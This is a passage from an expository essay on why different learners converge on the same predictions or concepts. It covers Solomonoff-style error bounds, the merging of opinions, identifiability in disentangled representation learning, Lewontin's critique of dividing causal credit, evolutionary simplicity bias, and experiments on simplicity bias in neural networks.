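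Later work has described the learner's contribution more specifically. Teney and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that untrained networks do not automatically prefer simple functions. The preference depends on common components such as the ReLU, a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the researchers could build networks that preferred complicated functions. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that a flexible set of hypotheses with a mild preference for simple ones explains why large models generalise, and that this holds outside neural networks too. The preference also does not match Kolmogorov complexity closely. Goldblum and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind most language models, does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out many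 algorithms that have short descriptions. Present-day networks therefore share a simplicity bias partly because engineers kept using the components that produce one.

### When the starting bias washes out

Learners with different biases can still end up with the same predictions. Consider a learner that keeps a list of hypotheses, gives each one a weight, and updates the weights by the rules of probability. Let *w* be the initial weight of the true hypothesis, and suppose for simplicity that the true hypothesis determines every observation with certainty. Call *p_t* the probability that the learner gives, just before step *t*, to what then happens. Multiplying all these probabilities together gives the probability that the learner assigned in advance to the whole sequence. That is at least *w*, because the true hypothesis alone contributes *w* to it. Taking logarithms, the sum of ln(1/*p_t*)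 is at most ln(1/*w*). Since 1 − *p* is never more than ln(1/*p*),

the sum of (1 − *p_t*) over all steps ≤ ln(1/*w*).

Each term is how far the learner fell short of certainty about what came next. The sum over infinitely many steps is finite, so the shortfalls must shrink towards zero.

In Solomonoff's scheme, a hypothesis of complexity *K* has a weight of about 2^(−*K*), so the limit becomes *K* ln 2. In 1978 Solomonoff extended the result to processes that involve chance. If a computable process μ generates the observations, the expected sum of squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones is less than *K*(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* loosely describes such totals as the number of mistakes a learner makes before learning the process.

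The bound also shows how much a poorly suited bias can add to a learner's error. If the true law takes 300 bits to describe on one machine and 340 on another, the limits on total error are about 208 and 236. The extra 40 bits raise the limit by about 28 units over all time, which is trivial in a long run of data. A million extra bits would raise it by almost 700,000.

However, the bound limits the total error, not when it occurs. A learner with a bias towards grue makes its few mistakes only after the critical date, and the bound does not limit how late that date can be. The bound also does not directly compare the learner's mistakes with those of someone who knows the true probabilities but still cannot predict every outcome. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* derives a separate bound for that comparison.

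Two learners that both approach the truth also approach each other. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this in 1962, which statisticians know as the merging of opinions. Let *P* and *Q* be two probability distributions over everything that might ever be observed. *P* is absolutely continuous with respect to *Q* if every event to which *Q* gives probability zero also has probability zero under *P*. If so, then with probability 1 according to *P*,

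the largest value of |*P*(*D* | data up to *t*) − *Q*(*D* | data up to *t*)| → 0 as *t* grows,

where *D* ranges over all possible events. These include events in the distant future and patterns that take infinitely long to complete, as well as the next observation. Let *P* be the true process and *Q* a learner. As long as the learner's prior does not rule out the truth, in the sense of giving probability zero to something that can really happen, its opinions about the whole future will come to match the true probabilities.

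*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates merging with two agents who have different beliefs about the bias of a coin and watch the same tosses. How long merging takes depends on how far apart the two start. Suppose the coin is fair, Ann has no opinion about it, and Ben starts as if he had already seen 90 heads in 100 tosses. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, Ann puts the chance of another head at 50% and Ben at 70%. After 10,000 tosses, Ben is at 50.4%. But if he had started as if from 9,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, he would still be at 70% after 10,000 real tosses. An initial conviction a hundred times stronger takes a hundred times as much data to correct.

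If Ben were instead completely certain that the coin lands heads two times in three, no run of tosses would change his mind. This is the simplest way to violate Blackwell and Dubins's condition. Ann violates it less obviously. She spreads her belief over a continuum of possible biases, so she gives probability zero to the coin's being exactly fair. If the coin is fair, her forecast for the next toss approaches 50% as the tosses go on, but she still gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads being exactly one half, which is certain for a fair coin. Her opinions about the next toss therefore merge with the truth, but her opinions about the infinite future never do. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary, as well as sufficient, for merging in the full sense.

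The condition also explains what goes wrong in the no-free-lunch setting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who considered a learner that treats all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s alike. This learner gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no program can produce, so it rules out in advance every pattern that a program could describe. There are uncountably many infinite sequences, and a learner can give positive weight to only countably many of them, such as those that some program prints. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, if any learner can merge with every process in a given class, then so can one that weights a countable list of hypotheses from the class.

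The theorem does not rule out a shared mistake, because its "with probability 1" is relative to *P*. Two learners may each be certain that their opinions will merge even though both have ruled out the process that generates the data, and then neither has any guarantee. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, distinguishes models that give some weight to every hypothesis one can describe from models that exclude some outright, and he puts practically all of today's machine learning in the second group. A network with a fixed architecture cannot represent every process, so if it has the wrong architecture, more data may not correct it. Muhlstein also argues that biases come from earlier experience, because engineers choose designs based on what worked before, and evolution and culture shaped people's biases in a similar way. On that view, two learners may share a bias because both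 inherited it from the same earlier observations.

### Identical observations, different latent variables

More data cannot change a learner's preference between hypotheses that give the same probability to every possible observation, as the rival descriptions of the gear do. Such hypotheses can have very different latent variables.

Imagine small pictures of a disc that varies in horizontal position, *z*₁, and in size, *z*₂. The two vary independently, and each follows the standard bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with variance 1. Now define two other quantities,

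*u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

On a graph with *z*₁ and *z*₂ as its axes, the *u* and *v* axes are the same axes turned by 45 degrees, with one reversed. Both *u* and *v* have variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of *z*₁ and *z*₂, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so *u* and *v* are also two independent standard Gaussians.

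A second model of the pictures could therefore sample *u* and *v* at random, calculate the position as (*u* + *v*)/√2 and the size as (*u* − *v*)/√2, and draw the disc. It produces every picture exactly as often as the first model does, so no set of pictures favours one model over the other. But its latent variables are entangled with position and size, because increasing *u* both moves the disc to the right and enlarges it. Any other angle works as well as 45 degrees, except for right angles, which only swap or reverse the axes, so there are infinitely many such models. Simplicity is no more reliable a guide here than it was for the gear, because changing the reference machine can reverse such a small difference in length.

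Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that the problem is not limited to Gaussians. Researchers in this field try to train networks, without labels, to form disentangled representations, in which each internal variable corresponds to one real factor such as position, size or lighting. Theorem 1 covers any two or more independent continuous latent variables whose distribution has a density. It shows that infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave this distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. The proof stretches each variable until it is Gaussian, rotates the Gaussians, and undoes the stretching. The original and transformed models generate the same observations, but a representation that separates the factors of the original model entangles those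 of the transformed one. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the same researchers add that even infinite data would not help.

The theorem still allows some forms of conceptual convergence. The transformation is one-to-one, so someone who knows *u* and *v* can calculate position and size exactly, and each set of concepts can be translated into the other. But if any one-to-one translation counts, then Wentworth's system that encrypts its inputs also shares its concepts with everyone else. A claim of conceptual convergence therefore has to specify which translations it allows. Researchers on identifiability, the study of when observations determine a model's hidden variables, routinely do this by calling a model identifiable "up to" certain changes, such as reordering or rescaling the variables.

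Locatello and colleagues also tested six published methods in practice. Each adds a different penalty to the same type of network to encourage it to separate the factors. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on each of seven datasets, and so trained more than 12,000 networks. The seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights. The datasets were images of simple shapes, toys and cars for which the researchers knew the true factors, so they could score how well each network had separated them.

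The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. A bad setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one. Networks with the same architecture, objective and data still arranged their internal variables differently enough to score very differently. Since a score measures a network's distance from the true factors and not from other networks, even two runs with equal scores may have had different arrangements, so the spread of scores probably understates the disagreement. These were small networks trained on artificial images, and the result may not carry over to large models trained on varied data.

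The researchers could not tell from anything available during training which runs had succeeded. They tried choosing among them by how well the networks reconstructed the images, and by other measures that need no labels, but found no reliable link between these measures and the scores. They also tried settings that had worked on other datasets, but a network chosen this way did at least as well as a random one in only 59% of trials, or 55% if the scoring method also changed. Networks with better-separated factors did not reliably need fewer examples to learn a later task, so a learner judged on such tasks would be under little pressure to settle on position and size. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation*, a longer study by the same team with over 14,000 networks and an eighth dataset, reached the same main conclusions.

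### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

Locatello and colleagues concluded that separating the factors requires both a bias in the method and some matching structure in the data. Researchers studying identifiability have since specified which assumptions are enough to separate them.

Some of these assumptions are about the world that generates the data. In 1994 the signal-processing researcher Pierre Comon showed that independent factors can be recovered up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian and the observations are a linear mixture of them. The disc illustrates why. If its position and size vary independently and evenly between two limits, a plot of one against the other fills a square. Along axes turned by 45 degrees the square is a diamond, and the new variables *u* and *v* are not independent, because *v* must be zero when *u* takes its largest value. Only the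 original axes give independent variables. The result depends on the mixture being linear, because Theorem 1 applies to evenly distributed variables too when curved transformations are allowed.

Gaussian factors become identifiable if their behaviour changes over time. Suppose the variance of the disc's position rises from 1 to 4 halfway through the recording while the variance of its size stays at 1. In the second half the covariance of *u* and *v* is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, although position and size still are. A learner that looks for variables that stay independent throughout will find position and size. Pairs of pictures can also make the factors identifiable. If the two pictures in each pair show discs of the same size in different positions, then *u* and *v* both change within the pair, and only size, or some function of it, stays the same. Locatello and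 colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers had already moved towards time-dependent or grouped data for this reason. An agent that can push the disc without enlarging it would get similar information by doing so.

More recent results rely on how the factors combine. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady et al., 2024) assumes that parts of the same concept interact in more complicated ways than parts of different concepts do. In a picture of a cup and a chair, for example, how the handle looks depends in complicated ways on the cup's tilt but very little on the chair. The paper proves that under this assumption a learner can recover the separate concepts even when the factors are not independent. This comes close to the claim that the world has natural divisions that a learner should follow. But the learner must still look for these divisions, since a model that ignores them fits the observations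 equally well.

Other assumptions are about the learner. A language model turns the preceding text *x* into a vector *f*(*x*), has another vector *g*(*y*) for each possible next word *y*, and makes the probability of *y* proportional to e^(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)), where the dot is the inner product. For any two words *y* and *y*′,

ln [*P*(*y* | *x*) / *P*(*y*′ | *x*)] = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*′)).

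If the word vectors differ in enough independent directions, these equations determine *f*(*x*) completely once the word vectors are known. Two models of this form that give the same probabilities to every next word after every text must therefore have internal vectors that differ only by a fixed linear transformation. In this case predictive convergence brings a form of conceptual convergence, because the learners share a rule for turning vectors into probabilities. Marconato and colleagues (2024) extended this result in *All or None* to models whose word vectors are less varied. They showed that, under suitable conditions, certain linear patterns occur either in all models with the same predictions or in none. In one such pattern, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

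The same kind of uniqueness holds for networks that sort examples into classes. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger et al., 2024) proves that a network trained in the usual way recovers the factors behind its data up to a linear transformation. The proof assumes that the examples of each class cluster around a point in the space of factors, and it also makes assumptions about the form of the network.

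However, a rotation by 45 degrees is a linear transformation, so uniqueness up to a linear transformation does not determine whether the learners use position and size or *u* and *v*. It guarantees that the two learners' vectors carry the same information and that a matrix can convert either set into the other, but it does not identify the directions that people would call concepts. Identifying those would require a further assumption, such as that the factors change over time or that the learner is biased toward certain axes.

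The result for language models also requires the predictions to be exactly equal, which separately trained models never achieve. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of difference between probability distributions, while their internal vectors are very different. They also observed this in networks trained on a standard set of photographs. They then defined a stricter measure of closeness that does guarantee similar vectors. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by that measure and had more similar vectors.

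## Whether credit can be divided between world and learner

The results on identifiability show that unique latent variables require assumptions about the world, the learner or both. An example small enough to calculate exactly shows the problem with dividing credit for convergence into percentages, such as 70% for world structure and 30% for learner bias.

### Two learners and a row of labels

A simple example has a row of places, each labeled 0 or 1. In a structured world, a single coin toss decides every label, so the row is all 0s or all 1s, while in an unstructured world each place has its own toss. Two learners each see the label of a different place and then predict the label of a third. Biased learners predict the label they saw, and unbiased learners guess by tossing their own coins.

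Two biased learners in a structured world see the same label and make the same prediction, so they agree 100% of the time. In the other three combinations of world and learners, agreement is 50%. Unbiased learners toss separate coins whatever the world is like, and biased learners in an unstructured world repeat two labels that have no connection with each other. If *S* is 1 in a structured world and 0 otherwise, and *B* is 1 for biased learners and 0 otherwise, then

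agreement = 50% + 50% × *S* × *B*.

The product *S* × *B* is a pure interaction. Structure adds 50 points if the learners are biased and nothing if they are not, and bias likewise adds 50 points only if the world is structured.

This agreement is predictive convergence. The learners' internal concepts could still differ. One biased learner might represent a property of the whole row while another just copies the last label it saw, and their predictions would be identical.

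### Dividing the variance

Analysis of variance is the usual statistical method for dividing the variation in an outcome among several factors. If the four combinations are equally common, average agreement is 62.5%. It is 75% in structured worlds and 50% in unstructured ones, so the type of world moves agreement 12.5 points above or below the average. The type of learner has the same effect. Adding both effects to the average gives 87.5% for biased learners in a structured world, but the actual figure is 100%, which leaves 12.5 points for the interaction. The other three combinations also differ from the sum by 12.5 points in one direction or the other. Variance is the average squared deviation, so the world, the bias and the interaction each contribute 12.5², or about 156, which is a third of the total.

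The shares change if some combinations are more common than others. Let *p* be the fraction of worlds that are structured and *q* the fraction of learner pairs that are biased, and let the two vary independently. The variances are

- world: 2,500 × *q*² × *p*(1 − *p*)
- bias: 2,500 × *p*² × *q*(1 − *q*)
- interaction: 2,500 × *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)

If nine worlds in ten are structured and one pair of learners in ten is biased, the variances due to the world, bias and their interaction are about 2, 182 and 20, or 1%, 89% and 10% of the total. If one world in ten is structured and nine pairs in ten are biased, the world accounts for 89% and bias for 1%. Worlds and learners behave the same way in both cases, and only the proportion of each type differs.

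In the extreme case, every pair is biased. The bias then gets none of the credit and the world gets 100%, although without the bias there would be no agreement beyond chance. Similarly, if someone trains networks on many different datasets but all the networks have the same simplicity bias, the datasets will seem to explain everything, much as they did to the OpenAI employee who concluded that the dataset determines a model's behaviour.

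### Changing what the learners see

In the example, agreement depends on the data as well as on the world and the learners' bias. If both learners look at the same place, bias alone makes them agree in either type of world, because they repeat the same label. In an unstructured world, though, their shared prediction is right only half the time. If both learners look at every place, including the one in question, they need neither structure nor bias. They can report the label they saw, assuming only that it has not changed since.

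| Agreement | They see different places | They see the same place | They see every place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured world, biased learners | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Structured world, unbiased learners | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Unstructured world, biased learners | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Unstructured world, unbiased learners | 50% | 50% | 100% |

An analysis of variance would attribute all the variation in agreement in the middle column to bias. In the last column the learners always agree perfectly, so there is no variance to divide between world and bias.

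A learner's bias need not be sensible. A contrarian learner, for example, predicts the opposite of the label it saw. In a structured world, two contrarians always agree and are always wrong. A contrarian never agrees with a learner that repeats the label it saw, which is worse than chance. Matching biases are therefore necessary for agreement, but they make learners accurate only if they also match the world.

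### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general objection to dividing credit this way in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). He was writing about heritability, the share of the variance in a trait that genetic differences account for. He argued that a trait can have a heritability of 100% in one population and still respond to a simple environmental change. Otherwise, he pointed out, nobody could treat an inborn error of metabolism. A high heritability therefore does not mean, as some researchers had thought, that changes in the environment could do little to alter a trait.

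Lewontin traced the mistake to a confusion between choosing among alternative causes and separating causes that act together. A doctor may need to find out whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from many ordinary genes acting with the environment. Those are alternative explanations, whereas genes and environment act together in every individual. Lewontin compared separating their contributions to dividing credit for a wall. If two workers both lay bricks, counting each one's bricks measures what each contributed. If one only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. In the row of labels, both the world and the learners are at work whenever biased learners agree in a structured world, so asking which of them produced the agreement treats joint causes as alternatives.

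Analysis of variance appears to avoid the absurdity of dividing an outcome between its causes, because it divides only deviations from a population's average. Lewontin objects that the result then describes only that population. A small share for genes may mean that genes have little influence on the trait, or that members of the population have nearly the same genes, and the analysis does not show which. Similarly, a bias that every learner has gets no credit, even if it strongly influences the concepts they form.

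A factor's share also doesn't predict what would happen if the factor stopped varying. When the four combinations are equally common, the total variance in the row example is about 469. If every world became structured, half the pairs would always agree and the other half would agree 50% of the time, so the variance would rise to 625. If every world became unstructured, the variance would fall to zero. Lewontin found the same effect in his diagrams of genes and environments, where removing one source of variation could increase the total variation.

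Lewontin allowed one exception. If the effects of the factors add, meaning that each factor has the same effect whatever the value of the other, the analysis does recover the causal relation. Researchers often assume that effects add because the interaction they measured was small, but Lewontin thought this circular, since a narrow range of conditions can hide a large interaction. For example, suppose that structure in the world and bias in the learner each have no effect without the other. If nine worlds in ten are structured and nine pairs in ten are biased, the interaction still accounts for only 5% of the variance, and the world and the bias account for about 47% each.

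Lewontin wanted to replace variance shares with norms of reaction, which are tables or curves that give the outcome for every combination of factors. He plotted some from older measurements of how well fruit-fly larvae survived at three temperatures. Many of the curves crossed, so a genetic type that survived well at one temperature did badly at another. The table of agreement rates above is a norm of reaction for the two learners.

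### When causes can share the credit

Credit can be divided easily in some physical cases. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, starts with a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity, and asks which contributes more. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges. Neither calculation depends on the other, and the two forces come in the same units and add. If gravity pulls with three newtons and electricity pulls the same way with two, gravity is responsible for three-fifths of the acceleration. Apportioning credit requires that each cause make a separate contribution, in a common unit, and that there be a known rule for combining them.

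In this case, neither world structure nor learner bias raises agreement above chance on its own, but together they raise it by 50 points. Their separate effects therefore don't add up to their joint effect. The 50 points could be split evenly by convention, but any two causes that have no effect separately would get the same split, so it would give no information about these two.

Epidemiologists meet this problem when they calculate what fraction of a disease would disappear without a given exposure. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that these fractions can add up to more than 100% when there are several exposures. Removing either structure or bias would eliminate all 50 points in the row, so the fractions add up to 200%. The paper's remedy is to credit whole sets of causes that are sufficient together. This correctly gives the pair "structure and bias"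 100%, but it does not divide the credit between them.

A change of scale can sometimes turn an interaction into a sum. Suppose that a world is structured with probability *s* and that each learner repeats its label with probability *b* and otherwise guesses. Agreement above chance is then 50 × *s* × *b*² points. Doubling *s* always doubles this excess and doubling *b* quadruples it, so the effects add on a logarithmic scale. If both *s* and *b* rise from 0.25 to 0.5, the excess grows eightfold, with structure contributing a factor of two and bias a factor of four. This method can divide credit only for a change between two situations in which both causes are already present. Dividing credit for the whole excess would mean starting from zero, where the logarithm is undefined.

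### Questions that stay well posed

The philosopher Robert Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, shares Lewontin's view of analysis of variance but doubts that interacting causes are beyond measurement. He defines the strength of a cause as the difference it makes while everything else stays the same:

strength of *C* = *E*(*C*₁ and *W*) − *E*(*C*₀ and *W*),

where *E* is the size of the effect, *C*₁ is the actual state of the cause, *C*₀ is a stated alternative, and *W* is the background. A cause has no single strength, because the answer depends on the alternative and on the background. Once both are fixed, there is a definite answer, for one plant as well as for a whole field.

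In Northcott's invented example, plants differ in fertiliser and breed, and fertiliser accounts for 36 times as much of the variation in height as breed does. But a farmer might be able to either use a slightly better mixture of fertilisers, which would add 3 units to the average height, or use the best breed for every plant, which would add 5. The farmer should change the breed. Fertiliser and breed do not interact in this example, so a factor's share of the variance can be a poor guide to action even when effects add.

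When each cause is compared with its total absence, world and bias in the row are equally strong, at 50 points each, as genes and environment are for a plant that would not exist without either. Their strengths differ under other comparisons. If two repeating learners are compared with two contrarians in a structured world, the choice of bias makes no difference to agreement but changes accuracy by 100 points.

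So "how much is due to the world?" has no answer, but several narrower questions do:

- Would the same learners, with the same access to data, still agree if the world lacked a certain structure? In the row, biased learners that see different places would fall from 100% to 50%.
- Would learners with some other stated bias agree in the same world? Contrarians would, and guessers would agree only by chance.
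- Would the learners agree if each saw different data, or more of it? Biased learners that see the same place in an unstructured world agree only because their data are the same.
- How far can the learners' biases differ from each other before agreement fails? In a structured world one contrarian in a pair of repeaters is enough to reduce it to zero.
- Would the learners still be right, and not merely in agreement, after any of these changes?

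Each question applies separately to predictions and to internal concepts, and the answers may differ. The answers to the different questions need not add up to 100%, because each question compares a different pair of situations.

Answering these questions requires naming a factor that someone could measure and change. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, argues that Lewontin's own examples blur this point because they do not clearly separate effects from measurable factors. Knowing that plants grow taller in one location than in another does not show whether the soil or the rain is responsible. Similarly, finding that models trained on dataset A agree more than models trained on dataset B would not show whether structure in the world is the reason, because dataset A might only contain more copies of the same pages.

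### When the world selects its learners

The example so far has let world and bias vary independently, but evolution and engineers tend to keep learners whose bias suits their world. Suppose this went so far that biased pairs occurred only in structured worlds and unbiased pairs only in unstructured ones. The agreement rate could then be predicted exactly from either the type of world or the type of learner, so each factor would account for all of the variance. Observation alone could not separate them, and it would take an experiment that created the missing combinations.

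Selection can produce such a match. In a simple example, a structured world starts with equal numbers of repeaters, contrarians and guessers, and each learner leaves offspring in proportion to how often it is right. Repeaters are always right, guessers are right half the time, and contrarians are never right. At first, two learners drawn at random agree half the time, because pairs that always agree are as common as pairs that never do. After one generation the contrarians are gone and repeaters outnumber guessers two to one. After ten generations the ratio is 1,024 to one, and two random learners agree about 99.9% of the time. In an unstructured world, all three types are right half the time, so their proportions stay equal on average and agreement stays at 50%.

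Even with selection, a structured world does not guarantee that learners converge, because selection can only favour a bias that some learner already has. If the starting population were half contrarians and half guessers, the guessers would take over in the structured world and agreement would fall from 62.5% to 50%.

Engineers select learners too, for example by cross-validation or, as Muhlstein noted, by reusing designs that worked before. Teney and colleagues built networks that prefer complicated functions, which shows that engineers had other designs to choose from. It is hard to say how much of the simplicity bias in today's networks comes from this selection, since there is no record of how often designs survived because their biases were suitable and how often because they ran well on the available hardware.

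In *Perceptual-Cognitive Universals as Reflections of the World*, the psychologist Roger Shepard suggested that the principles of the mind may reflect universal principles of the world in which it evolved. He added that the mental principles must be stated in terms of the abstract spaces suited to the objects that matter to the organism. This raises the old difficulty about languages of description, since a principle that is elegant in one space can be clumsy in another. *Internalization* (2001) accepts that the geometry Shepard used describes how people perceive motion, but denies that he showed evolution to have put this geometry into the mind. The objection also applies to the row, since a learner that repeats its label may have inherited the habit or learned it from seeing a hundred uniform rows before.

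### Simplicity that arrives before selection

Evolution can also produce simplicity without selecting for it. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) asked why so many biological structures are symmetric when only a tiny minority of possible structures are. They simulated the evolution of flat shapes made of square tiles that assemble themselves. Each genome was a string of bits that specified the tiles and which of their edges stick together. Every shape with 16 tiles received the same, maximal fitness, so selection did not favor any of these shapes over another.

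There are 13,079,255 shapes of that size. The 17 most symmetric are about a millionth of them, yet they made up about 30% of the shapes that the simulated populations settled on. A symmetric shape can reuse the same few instructions, which leaves much of the genome free to vary. Many more genomes therefore produce it, and random mutation finds it more often. This resembles Solomonoff's idea of running random bits as programs on a universal machine, where outputs with short programs come up most often. When Johnston and colleagues generated 100 million genomes at random, without evolution, each shape appeared about as often as in the evolutionary runs.

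They found similar patterns in nature. Natural protein complexes with six parts are far more symmetric than the full set of possible ones. RNA molecules 30 units long have about three million possible folding patterns, and a database of natural molecules contains 17,603 of them. The frequencies of these patterns in the database had a correlation of 0.71 with their frequencies in random sequences. The researchers conclude that the main cause is bias in the variation that mutation supplies, and that natural selection plays a smaller part.

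This is good evidence about molecules, where one can list what might have evolved and compare it with what did, but much weaker evidence about minds. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, leave open whether the same bias shapes brains, and agree that asymmetry may be useful there. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias towards simplicity in biomorphs, branching figures that Richard Dawkins devised as a simple model of how bodies develop, but describes clear evidence from real development as likely to be harder to get. These studies don't connect a brain's shape to the hypotheses it favours, so even a brain with a simple, symmetric shape might not favour simple hypotheses.

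One member of the team also published an argument from the opposite direction. Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, considers shapes that are the best solution to some problem, as a sphere is for enclosing a volume with the least surface. To describe the best solution, one can list all candidates of size *n*, score each one, sort them, and take the first. For the candidate *x* in position *r* of the sorted list,

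*K*(*x* given *n*) ≤ *K*(the set of candidates given *n*) + *K*(the scoring rule) + *K*(*r* given *n*) + constant.

If the set of candidates and the scoring rule both have short descriptions, then so does the best candidate, which is at position *r* = 1 in the ranking. For example, if strings of *n* bits are scored by how many 1s they contain, the best string is all 1s. The worst candidate is just as simple, because its position is also easy to state.

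Dingle also concludes that two different simple scoring rules are more likely to have the same winner than two random rules, because the winners of simple rules come from the small set of simple candidates. Learners shaped by different simple goals might therefore resemble one another more than one would expect. But the set is small only by comparison, and if the winners have descriptions of up to 50 bits, it may contain as many as 2^50 candidates, or about a million billion. Two simple rules could therefore still rarely share a winner. Dingle gives a rule and its reverse as an exception, since the best candidate under one is the worst under the other.

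He calls the explanation from genomes internal and the one from outside constraints external, which is close to the distinction between learner and world. Either may be enough to explain simple shapes. Simple shapes appeared in the tile simulations even though the outside constraint did not favour any one shape of the right size over another, and Dingle's best candidate would be simple even if the process that generated the candidates had no bias. If both causes are present and each would be enough alone, removing either one changes nothing, and the epidemiologists' fractions add up to zero, whereas in the row of labels they added up to 200%. The boundary between internal and external is also not sharp, since the rules that turn a genome into a folded molecule are themselves physics and chemistry.

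### A world explanation or a learner explanation?

If selection has given learners a bias that suits their world, whether their agreement counts as a fact about the world or about the learners depends on what one imagines changing. Suppose the repeaters that took over in the uniform rows are moved to a row where the labels alternate, 0, 1, 0, 1. To predict the label at the third place, one looks at the place to its left and the other at the place to its right. Both see the same label, so they still always agree, but they are now always wrong. They keep repeating the label they see, as they did in their old world, and one would have to change the learners to stop them.

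If the whole history were repeated in the alternating world, with the same starting mixture and the same view of the two neighbouring places, the contrarians would always be right and would take over. The world thus explains which bias the learners came to have, and that bias partly explains why they agree today. The learner explanation is more useful for questions about existing learners in a new environment. The world explanation is more useful for questions about learners with an independent history, such as animals from another planet, provided that their variation included a suitable bias and that success depended on the same kind of prediction.

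When learners have inherited the same bias, their agreement is weaker evidence that the structure of the world explains their shared concepts, because it reflects a single process of selection. This applies to people with the same ancestors and to networks with the same copied architecture.

Selecting learners for accurate predictions also has limited influence on which concepts they form. A learner that represents the common label of the whole row and a learner that copies the last label it saw are right equally often, so both survive unless one needs more resources or does better at some other task.

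## Experiments that vary the world or the learner

Experiments on networks can answer some of the narrower questions about convergence, because a researcher can change a network's design or its data, train it again, and see whether the result is the same. Most of these experiments change only the world or only the learner, and many measure how well networks perform instead of how much they agree.

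### Tuning a network's preference for simplicity

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied both the world and the learner in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They trained small networks on tasks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, so a complete rule is a list of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 rules. The world in this experiment is the target rule, which the researchers chose to be simple or complicated. Each network saw the right answers for 64 combinations and had to predict the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit any 64 answers, and a learner that picked one of these at random would predict no better than chance.

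The researchers measured a rule's complexity by how well a compression program shortens its 128 bits. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, had used the same measure, which builds on the Lempel–Ziv algorithm. The algorithm reads a string and keeps a dictionary of the segments it finds, so a repetitive string needs only a short dictionary. The measure depends on the order of the 128 combinations, just as description length in general depends on the language used. Other measures, such as the number of operations in a short logical formula for the rule, gave similar results.

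The networks had ten layers of 40 units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. Before training, the researchers drew every weight at random from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. When σ is small, the sums mostly stay where tanh is close to a straight line, and similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. When σ is large, most units are near −1 or 1, so a small difference between two inputs can flip some of them, and the difference grows with every layer. A random network with σ = 1 therefore tends to compute simple rules, and this tendency weakens as σ rises to 8. Changing σ barely affects ReLU networks, which is why earlier studies could show that networks have a simplicity bias but could not weaken it to test its effect.

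To measure the bias, Mingard and colleagues set the weights at random 100 million times, without training, and counted how often each rule appeared. At σ = 1, the probability of a particular rule of complexity *K* was roughly proportional to 2^(−*K*), as in Solomonoff's scheme. However, the number of rules with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. The two trends cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a rule at each level of complexity.

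A slightly weaker bias would not cancel the growth in the number of rules. If the probability of each rule fell as 2^(−0.9*K*), the chance of getting some rule of complexity *K* would grow as 2^(0.1*K*), and rules 100 bits more complex would be 1,024 times as common. The bias was also too weak in the networks with σ = 8. Their simplest rules were about 10^25 times as probable as the average rule, but random networks of this kind still mostly produced complicated rules.

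The data enter through a second factor. If a rule is wrong on a fraction ε of the combinations, the probability that it fits *m* randomly chosen examples is about (1 − ε)^*m*. A rule that is wrong on a tenth of the combinations has roughly one chance in 850 of fitting 64 examples. Multiplying the two factors gives a prediction for the complexity of the rule that a trained network will reach:

*P*(*K* | data) ∝ *P*(*K*) × average of (1 − ε)^*m*,

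where *P*(*K*) is the probability that an untrained network computes some rule of complexity *K*. The average covers the five rules of complexity *K* that are closest to the target. The first factor, which statisticians call the prior, comes from the network alone. The second, the likelihood, comes from the data alone.

The researchers then trained networks from 1,000 different starting points with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure, which adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of examples. The formula predicted the main features of the results for strongly and weakly biased networks, simple and complicated targets, and training sets of different sizes. It represents the contributions of the world and the learner as separate factors and multiplies them.

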